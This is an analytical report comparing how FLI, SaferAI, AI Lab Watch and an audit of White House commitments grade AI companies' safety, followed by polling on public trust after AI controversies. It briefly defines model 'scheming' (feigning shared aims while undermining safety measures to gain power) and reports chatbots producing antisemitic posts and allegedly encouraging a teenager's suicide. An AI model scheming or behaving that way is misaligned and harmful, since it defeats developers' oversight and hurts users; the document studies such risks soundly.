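The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants to change how the companies behave as well as measure it. According to its two-page summary, the index aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and FLI's home page lists it among recent projects alongside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, argues for binding safety standards on every company. Sabina Nong, the FLI researcher who led the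 collection of evidence, told Krishan that corporate self-governance is "in itself inadequate".

Tegmark and Nong may have reached these views because of the evidence. But FLI's staff choose the indicators, decide which incidents to include and write the summaries that reviewers read, so they could influence the grades considerably without assigning any.

Several reviewers also have strong public views. Axios notes that Russell, Krueger and Maharaj share significant concerns about advanced AI. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quotes Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress "scandalous". FLI says it picked reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. By conflicts of interest, it probably means ties with the companies, since the organisation of one reviewer, Revanur, campaigns for regulation.

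If these commitments bias the grades, they probably lower every company's grade. An organisation that wants binding rules benefits from a report in which no company scores above a C+, but it gains little from putting OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind. This is another reason to trust the ranking more than the letter grades. Anthropic also ranked first, even though three people with posts at FLI later signed the statement calling it "not a safe AI company", which suggests that hostility to a particular company doesn't decide the order.

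FLI publishes its grading sheets, which is a partial safeguard because anyone can check them for missing facts and dispute a grade. A stronger test would be to give the same sheets to a second panel with no record of campaigning on AI, such as aviation safety inspectors or insurers, and see whether it gave higher grades.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators are harder to defend because they reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with FLI itself. They cover whether the company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which FLI organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

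There is a decent case for the survey indicator because its questions cover matters on which companies publish little, every company has the same chance to reply, and the public can read the answers. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five leading companies "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release about the previous edition. Tegmark told Axios that the growing response "shows that they care".

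A company could publish the information the survey asks for on its own website and get no credit for the survey. A company that answers the survey can benefit twice, because useful answers also improve its grades on other indicators. FLI also records a full reply the same way as one that skips half the questions. It could fix most of this by giving credit for the information wherever a company publishes it.

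FLI justifies its superintelligence indicator by arguing that endorsing a ban publicly commits a company to restraint, especially when its leaders sign. Signing would be a notable step for a company trying to build superintelligence. But a careful developer could refuse because it thinks a ban would be unenforceable or would give a less careful developer the lead. In that case, the indicator measures agreement with FLI's policy rather than concern for other people's safety.

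Peng Zhang, the only chief executive who signed, illustrates the problem because his company, Z.ai, has no published safety framework and got an F for Existential Safety. FLI also lists signatures by current staff, including six at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, but these reflect the views of a few employees and don't commit their employers to anything.

Neither indicator seems to have affected the grades much. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but it got a D for Information Sharing, the same grade as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. Anthropic got the highest grade in the domain even though none of its leaders signed. We can't be certain, because reviewers chose their own weights and the companies differ in other ways.

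If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add about 0.07 (4.0 ÷ 60) to a company's overall score. That would make little difference to Anthropic, but xAI failed by only 0.05. Under equal weighting, xAI could have raised its F to a D- just by returning FLI's questionnaire.

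## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch score companies against written criteria

Each FLI reviewer decides how much each indicator counts, and the public doesn't see those weights. Other graders set their criteria and weights first, score every company on each criterion, and calculate the total from the weighted scores. Readers can then trace a total back to individual judgments and dispute any they think are wrong.

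This method still involves a lot of opinion, because someone has to choose the criteria, decide how much each is worth and judge whether a company meets it. In SaferAI's ratings, for instance, a board committee on risk counts three times as much as a senior risk officer. Fixed criteria also give a company no credit for a sensible precaution that nobody thought to list, whereas a panel could reward it.

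### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI is a research organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. All twelve companies had kept a promise, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, to publish a framework. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, but the scores leave out six companies, including Mistral, that made the same promise and did not publish a framework.

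The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, which adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification is about finding out what could go wrong. A company should cover the main risks in the research literature, search for unknown ones, and work out step by step how each could lead to harm.
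- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would warn that it is getting close to that limit.
- Risk treatment is about safeguards against theft of the model, misuse by customers, and a model that escapes its developers' control. The company should also keep checking that the safeguards work.
- Risk governance is about who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks them afterwards.

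In an ideal framework, these parts would fit together. A company might decide to accept no more than a 1% chance per year that its model causes $500 million of damage. It would then choose a test result that indicates a dangerous hacking ability, and a standard for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to bypass them. If the model reached that result and the safeguards fell short, the company would pause.

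None of the twelve companies comes close to meeting the criteria. OpenAI has one of the few numerical warning thresholds, which would be reached if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. No company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse or states what probability of disaster it would accept.

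Some of these criteria may be too demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators can base their estimates partly on decades of accidents and near misses, but AI developers have no comparable record, so a company that published a 1% figure might only be guessing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational and that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. Part of every company's shortfall is therefore due to the limits of the science rather than carelessness.

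### From a sentence to a percentage

Scorers give each criterion 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and every level has a written description. A score of 25% means the company has partly addressed the criterion but gives few details, while 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Scorers give more credit for firm commitments than for vague ones. xAI lost marks when it replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify".

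SaferAI's "Evaluation Frequency" criterion covers how often a company re-tests its models for dangerous capabilities. For full marks, the company should set the interval both in calendar time and by growth in the computing power used for training, and give clear reasons for its choice. SaferAI's scorers gave Anthropic 100% for promising, in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a full assessment when effective computing power had grown fourfold or when six months' worth of improvements made after training had accumulated.

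That score enters Anthropic's total in four steps:

1. Evaluation frequency makes up 25% of a group of five criteria on monitoring risk. Anthropic's other scores in the group were 75%, 50%, 10% and 50%, so the group gets 0.30 × 75 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.15 × (50 + 10 + 50) = 64%.
2. The group makes up 40% of continuous monitoring. With the other three groups added, continuous monitoring gets 0.40 × 64 + 0.40 × 43 + 0.10 × 77 + 0.10 × 5 = 51%.
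3. Continuous monitoring is half of risk treatment. The other half, on the safeguards themselves, got 32%, so risk treatment gets about 41%.
4. Risk treatment is a quarter of the total, which is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

Evaluation frequency is worth 1.25 points out of 100 (the product of the weights, 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25), and Anthropic earned all of them.

Anthropic in effect got its perfect score here for having a schedule of the right form, not for testing its models especially often. It had recently lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, as it noted in the framework. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and got 90%. The criterion also asks for a reason for the interval's length, but the scorers quoted only Anthropic's reason for measuring in calendar time.

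The weights can also hide an important change. A commitment to pause if safeguards prove inadequate is worth 3.25 points, and Anthropic scored 50% on it before dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. If that score fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would fall by only 1.6 points, probably putting it just behind OpenAI. Someone who saw only the two totals would not know that Anthropic had dropped a commitment its critics cared about so much.

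### What the twelve frameworks scored

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
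| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The table comes from the paper's main text. The appendix gives slightly different totals, including 35% for Anthropic, which seem to be left over from an earlier draft. SaferAI's researchers revised the paper in March 2026 but still scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, because the February 2026 version appeared after their assessment closed.

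The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it adopted the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve companies' frameworks. It is a fairer standard than 100%, because at least one company has already made each of the commitments it includes. The peer ceiling is 51%, almost three times the median score.

In governance, a company that copied the best answers would score 75%, but the median score is only 20%. Most companies therefore haven't adopted good practices that already exist. Only Anthropic clearly has a senior officer responsible for its framework, and only OpenAI and Naver describe a board committee that oversees risk decisions. In analysis and evaluation, copying the best answers would get a company only 28%, so companies may first have to invent better methods.

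Several gaps appear in nearly every framework. No company scored above 10% on searching for previously unknown risks before release. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, a gap that immature science does not easily explain.

The companies with the most capable models didn't always have the best commitments. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. Amazon, for example, described its security in the most detail, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. Perhaps the leaders could learn from them. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can make strict promises easily, since it may not have to act on them for years.

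A low score can reflect a disagreement about which risks matter. The model-testing organisation METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than only catastrophes. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature. SaferAI's scorers gave it 10% for how well it justified its exclusions. They may be right that its reasons were weak, but a company that worries mostly about faulty medical or legal advice was unlikely to score well on SaferAI's criteria.

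SaferAI also marks companies down for clauses that let them judge their risks relative to their competitors'. Anthropic, for example, had said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already created the same danger without them, because its own model would then add little risk. SaferAI's objection is that each company could use another's carelessness as an excuse. The companies can reply that holding back alone would put them at a great disadvantage and make nobody much safer. Both arguments are reasonable, but the scores reflect only SaferAI's.

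### How much to trust the scores

One researcher assigned the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, and a second did so for governance. Two others then reviewed everything for consistency. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so outsiders can check any of them, which is a clear advantage over FLI's confidential grades.

The scoring leaves room for judgment. On internal audit, G42 gets 10% in one part of the paper, 25% in two others and 50% in the older appendix table. Even the largest gap changes G42's total by only one point, because internal audit is worth 2.5 points. Using many criteria limits the effect of any single mistake, provided the mistakes don't all favour the same company.

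But a few criteria carry enough weight that changing one score could reorder companies with close totals. Covering the main risks in the literature is worth five points, so raising a company's score on that criterion by one step, from 50% to 75%, adds 1.25 points to its total. That is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two are best treated as tied. The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is much too large for one or two disputed scores to explain.

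G42's third place needs more caution because SaferAI helped the company to write its framework, as the paper discloses in a footnote. This could have raised G42's score without any favouritism, since SaferAI has firm views on what a framework should contain and would naturally have helped G42 to include it.

### What a low score shows

SaferAI scores what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's capabilities and tests), although it had committed to sharing such results. Its framework still earned 75% for reporting risks to the public. Another company that tests its models thoroughly but writes little about it might score 10%.

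SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. Its researchers later narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because big companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. They also had trouble interpreting research papers. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown risks, but outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a lasting practice or a single experiment. A framework is at least meant to be a continuing commitment. Because of the narrower scope, the scores now contain even less information about companies' conduct.

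A company could keep its promises and still set a threshold so high that a dangerous model passes, or hire auditors who know little about AI. SaferAI's scorers mostly check whether the company has a threshold or an auditor, because judging the quality of either would require access to internal documents.

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make them vague. "We may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than "we will pause", so a low score could result from legal caution. SaferAI's researchers accept that detailed commitments create legal risk, but argue that frameworks should provide this kind of accountability.

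A low score shows that outsiders have little to hold a company to, but it is weaker evidence that the company is careless, because careful work can go undocumented. There is some reason to think that frameworks overstate companies' safety practices more often than they understate them. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for its 2025 index stressed a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practices, though those reviewers were also mostly judging from outside the companies.

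Researchers could check some of the companies' promises against public evidence. If a company promises to test its models every six months, the dates of its published reports should give some indication of whether it does. But public evidence would not show whether its risk officer has ever stopped a release.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch (2025) is a website that lists actions companies can take against extreme risks and public information on whether they are taking them. Zach Stein-Perlman ran this scorecard mostly alone, and tried to judge what companies were doing, not only what they had promised. He started it because he worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The scorecard has no separate category for problems such as biased output.

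He grouped his criteria into seven categories. These were the scores on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
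| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

"Scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman thought companies should try to prevent this and prepare to catch models that do it, especially when using them internally. The best score in this category was 8%.

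His standards are demanding because he was asking whether companies would be ready for much more capable AI. In the security category, a company should prepare to keep its models safe from the world's best-resourced hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research, and Microsoft scored 0%. SaferAI gave Microsoft 49% for its security measures, the second-highest score of the twelve, because Microsoft had described them in detail and tied them to particular capabilities. A company can have good security by ordinary standards and still be unprepared for a determined attack by a major government.

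Weighting all seven categories equally would give Anthropic 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so the order of the top three depends less on his exact weights than on which categories he included. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning. Counting only those three, with their relative weights unchanged, would put Google DeepMind first with about 10% to Anthropic's 5%.

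Stein-Perlman wrote on the AI Lab Watch site that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. He announced a rebuilt version in May 2025 and said he mostly saw it as a collection of information (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*).

One reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing and much better than any substitute that currently exists", and that more cautious alternatives would convey less. A designer of the site added that without the numbers, visitors would face a huge amount of prose and not know where to look.

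Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but called it silly to give scores "based on guesswork". Many others disagreed, so Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered. Stein-Perlman had already defended the numbers to Hatfield-Dodds, but his defence doesn't settle the question either, because numbers can help people find their way around a website without measuring anything accurately.

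Lindström's objection is strongest against small differences. A different scorer could easily reverse the order of OpenAI's 32% for risk assessment and Google DeepMind's 29%, but almost certainly not that of Anthropic's 44% and Meta's 1%, unless the scorer used very different criteria. The percentages are best treated as a rough ordering with a few large gaps, so Anthropic's 27% doesn't mean that the company had done about a quarter of what safety requires.

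A second scorer would have helped make the scores more reliable and keep the project going. Stein-Perlman was also building a separate site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, which he described in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* as roughly the only analysis of its kind. In September 2025, he announced on the AI Lab Watch home page that he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch, though he might return or hand it to someone else. In the five categories with the most weight, no company's final score differed from July's by more than five points.

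As of late 2026, the scores are useful mainly as a historical record. Anthropic's 27%, for example, dates from before the company rewrote its framework and released several generations of much more capable models.

### Auditing promises

Stein-Perlman also kept a separate list of companies' commitments. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, he argued that when a company identifies a good action, it should announce that it is taking it and, where relevant, show that it has. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how often companies had done so.

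In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, including on outside testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government did not set up a system to monitor whether they complied.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator. A company got a 1 if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. News reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count. Companies could therefore raise their scores by publishing more, and a 0 could mean either that a company had broken its promise or that it hadn't published enough evidence of keeping it.

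The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM got 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI tied at 37%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model themselves. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the other results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon must have met one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17%. Companies may be sensible to say little here, since details of their security could help thieves. But for each indicator,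 at least one company met it publicly, so the others could probably say more.

Companies scored highest, with an average of 92%, on marking AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them. This figure is misleading because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Marking accounted for four of the 30 indicators, so a company that produced only text could gain 13 percentage points for a promise that didn't apply to it. It would be better to leave such indicators out of a company's total.

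Some promises were so vague that almost any step would satisfy them. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat every company alike, the scorers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. This makes the scores more consistent, but it also means OpenAI's 83% is closer to an upper limit on how far it had documented its promises than to an estimate of how well it had kept them.

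The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies published information on their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done so anyway to attract customers. To measure the commitments' effect, researchers would need to know what the same companies did before July 2023 or compare them with similar companies that never signed.

Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree about half the time. If both scorers said yes to roughly 53% of the indicators, they got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

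(75.6 − 50.2) ÷ (100 − 50.2) ≈ 0.51

All the authors then discussed and resolved the disputed scores together, so the final scores are probably more reliable than the initial disagreement suggests. Still, the scorers were answering yes-or-no questions about public documents, which should be among the easiest things to grade. Some of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, so better scorers could not have eliminated it.

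### Choosing between the methods

Anthropic got 80% from Wang and colleagues, 34% from SaferAI and 27% from AI Lab Watch. These scores are compatible because the graders set very different standards, and each percentage means little unless the reader knows what would have earned 100%. In Wang and colleagues' audit of promises, a company needed only some public evidence of a relevant step to earn a point. SaferAI looked for precise commitments of the kind found in older high-risk industries. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch graded companies on their readiness for AI that could threaten human survival.

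| Method | What it rewards | What it misses | How much rests on one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | Precise, firm commitments in a published framework | Whether the company keeps its commitments, and whether its thresholds and auditors are any good | A fair amount: one researcher made the first scores for three of the four dimensions, but two others reviewed them all |
| AI Lab Watch | Known actions and preparations against extreme risks | Unpublished work, ordinary harms, and everything since September 2025 | Almost everything: one person chose the criteria, weights and scores |
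| Audit of White House commitments | Public evidence of at least one step towards each promise | Conduct that contradicts the step, and whether the promise made any difference | Little: two people scored everything separately and the whole team settled disagreements |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Good practice across six domains, as expert reviewers see it | Most of what companies keep private, and how far the reviewers disagreed | Hard to tell: seven people reviewed, but each graded only some domains and their individual grades are secret |

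## How public trust moved after the controversies of 2023 to 2025

Between November 2023 and August 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each faced a public controversy over safety or honesty. The best repeated survey questions show no large fall in Americans' trust over that period. Trust later fell modestly, but in the only monthly series the fall began after the last of these controversies. Trust also moved in opposite directions among Democrats and Republicans, which the overall figures don't show.

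### What it takes to show that an event changed trust

Pollsters can show that trust changed by repeating a question with the same kind of sample, if the samples are large enough. To show that a particular event changed it, they also need polls from shortly before and after the event, and a way to separate its effect from any existing trend.

Separating a scandal's effect from a longer trend is usually the hardest part. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of American voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% thought the opposite. In 2019, only 35% were more concerned about tech companies, while 58% were more concerned about the government. Anyone who polled voters before and after a scandal in those seven years might have attributed part of that drift to the scandal.

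The usual way to separate a scandal's effect from wider changes in trust is to compare the company with others that were not involved. Suppose trust in OpenAI fell by six points after a scandal, while trust in Google fell by four over the same months. Only about two points of the fall would then appear specific to OpenAI. This comparison may understate the scandal's effect, since a scandal at one company can reduce trust in the whole industry.

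Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reached 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, between which opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. Comparing the two full samples, the centre estimated a rise of 6.9 to 16.6 percentage points. When it compared each repeat respondent's two answers, the range narrowed to 9.0 to 16.1 points.

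The range narrows because much of the variation between people is stable and cancels out. If one survey has a margin of error of *M*, the margin for the change is roughly

*M* × √(2(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With two separate samples *r* is zero, and the margin is 1.4*M*. For the data-centre question *r* was 0.55, which gives 0.95*M*. (Annenberg's actual gain was slightly smaller than this.) The drawback is that people who expect to be interviewed again may start paying more attention to the subject.

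### The main controversies

- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned, and Leike publicly accused the company of putting products before safety. Journalists then revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI, which dropped the rule.
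- March 2025: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later, and in August 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul summit commitments.
- July 2025: xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI deleted the posts and apologised, blaming a software update.
- August 2025: Journalists obtained internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

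### Pew's flat total

Pew's question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly is the repeated question closest to safety stewardship. Pew asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 5,119 in February 2026, and 59% had little or no confidence both times. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the share answering "none" rose from 20% to 21%, "some" rose from 24% to 25%, and the largest change in any answer was a two-point fall in "not sure".

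Each survey has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 2.3 points, and a smaller measured change could easily be chance. But if confidence had really fallen by exactly 2.3 points, random variation would have made the measured fall smaller than that about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a real fall would have to be about 1.43 times as large, or 3.2 points.

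Pew's result therefore makes a large, lasting loss of confidence very unlikely. It is compatible with a loss of a point or two, or with a larger loss that had faded by February 2026, six months after the last controversy. It can't measure the effect of Altman's dismissal or OpenAI's exit agreements, because Pew first asked the question after both.

Growing familiarity with chatbots may also have offset the controversies' effect on trust. The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44% between the two surveys, and many more people were using them. If familiarity made some people more comfortable with the companies, it could have masked a loss of confidence among others.

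General worry about AI was also flat over this period. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% in August 2024 (McClain and colleagues) and 37% in 2021. So most of the growth in concern came before the Gemini, Grok and Meta controversies.

### The parties moved apart

Gottfried and colleagues break down the Pew results by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

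| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 59% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 67% |

Republicans became more confident in companies by seven points, and Democrats less confident by six. Republicans and those who lean towards them made up about 46% of the 2026 sample and Democrats 49%, so the two movements almost exactly cancel:

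0.46 × (−7) + 0.49 × 6 ≈ −0.3 points

Each party's margin of error is probably about 2.4 points, which makes the margin for a change about 3.3. Both shifts are well above that, but a reader who saw only the 59% would think opinion had not moved.

Party loyalty explains this pattern better than the controversies do. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and confidence in the government changed in the same directions as confidence in companies, but by more. News about a chatbot flirting with children should have lowered confidence among supporters of both parties. Still, the two explanations overlap, because Elon Musk, the owner of Grok's developer, xAI, had worked for Trump's administration, and Democrats may have judged xAI more harshly for that reason.

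Axios (2026) found a similar split in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks companies by reputation. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

### Two series that rose and then fell

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans every year since 2023 whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "a lot" or "some" rose gradually to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The four-point fall is larger than chance would usually produce if each survey had an effective sample of at least about 1,000.

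Morning Consult has monthly figures, so it can date changes much more precisely. Its average net trust across ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in early 2025 to a peak of 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

Two other pollsters asked related questions before and after some of the controversies. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether businesses were transparent enough about their use of AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compared the shares of adults in Britain in October 2023 and June 2026 who thought AI had more risks than benefits. That period covers all five controversies, but the question was about the technology, not the companies.

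| Series | Period | Controversies in that period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 2023 to 2025 | Altman, exit agreements, Gemini | Rose to 31% |
| Bentley-Gallup: same question | 2025 to 2026 | Grok, Meta and the lawsuit | Fell to 27% |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies | August 2024 to February 2026 | Gemini, Grok, Meta and the lawsuit | 59% both times |
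| Morning Consult: net trust in ten AI brands | Early 2025 to October 2025 | Gemini, Grok, Meta and the lawsuit | Rose from 6.2 to 12.1 |
| Morning Consult: same measure | October 2025 to April 2026 | None of the five | Fell from 12.1 to 8.5 |
| Quinnipiac: businesses not transparent enough about AI | April 2025 to March 2026 | Grok, Meta and the lawsuit | 76%, largely unchanged |
| King's College London: AI has more risks than benefits | October 2023 to June 2026 | All five | Rose from 48% to 52% |

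In the monthly series, average trust in AI brands was higher two months after the Grok, Meta and lawsuit controversies than before them. This weakens the case that they caused the 2026 fall in the annual Bentley-Gallup series. A delayed reaction is possible, since a lawsuit can stay in the news for a long time, but the longer the delay, the more other events could be responsible.

Morning Consult suggests some possible causes from late 2025: layoffs that big technology companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. This explanation rests only on timing, but the Quinnipiac polls give some support to the part about jobs. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in those polls, while opinion on business transparency hardly moved.

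The Bentley-Gallup results fit the same pattern. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This age group also had the largest increase Gallup mentions in the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 13 points. People who fear for their careers may say they distrust businesses on AI even if they have no new doubts about safety tests or honesty.

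The surveys show different trends among Republicans. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, their trust fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, while Pew found that they had become more confident since 2024. Both results could be right if Republicans' trust rose sharply after Trump's election and then partly fell back. The questions also differ in wording.

Morning Consult found that Republicans' net trust stayed near 18 over the winter, while Democrats' fell from above 12 to 7.4. Another chart in the same report shows Democrats at 10.9 for March and April 2026, perhaps because the chart uses a different set of brands. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gap between the parties.

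### Did the companies involved lose more trust?

Morning Consult also found that net trust in xAI fell 5.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest drop of any brand. Meta AI lost 5.0 points and OpenAI lost 2.2. These drops appear to fit the controversies, since all three companies had one in July or August 2025.

Five other brands can serve as a comparison group: Anthropic (+1.4), Apple Intelligence (+1.2), Microsoft Copilot (−0.6), DeepSeek (−1.5) and Perplexity (−5.4). None of them was involved in the controversies listed above. Their average change is

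(1.4 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 1.5 − 5.4) ÷ 5 ≈ −1.0

Relative to this group, xAI lost about 4.5 points, Meta AI 4.0 and OpenAI 1.2. But Perplexity lost almost as much as xAI without any comparable scandal, so a brand can evidently lose that much in a year for other reasons. Grok had a second scandal in this period, when it generated sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026.

Sampling error is another problem. For net trust, where *t* is the share who trust a brand and *d* the share who distrust it, the margin of error before weighting is

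1.96 × √((*t* + *d* − (*t* − *d*)²) ÷ *n*)

In spring 2026, 38% of adults trusted Meta AI and 30% distrusted it, for a net trust of 8 points. Morning Consult's monthly samples range from 700 to 5,000 people per brand. With 700 respondents, the margin of error would be 6.1 points for Meta AI's net trust and 8.6 points for a change between two months. With 5,000, the margin for a change would be 3.2 points. Meta AI's five-point fall would therefore exceed the margin with 5,000 respondents a month, but could be sampling error with 700. OpenAI's 2.2-point change would be within the margin even with 5,000.

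Gemini is the clearest case of a controversy with no visible loss of trust. In the year after Google's late model card, Gemini's net trust rose by six points in the United States and by 4.6 points even in Britain, where the parliamentarians had complained. Most Gemini users probably never heard about the missing safety paperwork, though it matters a great deal to people who grade AI companies.

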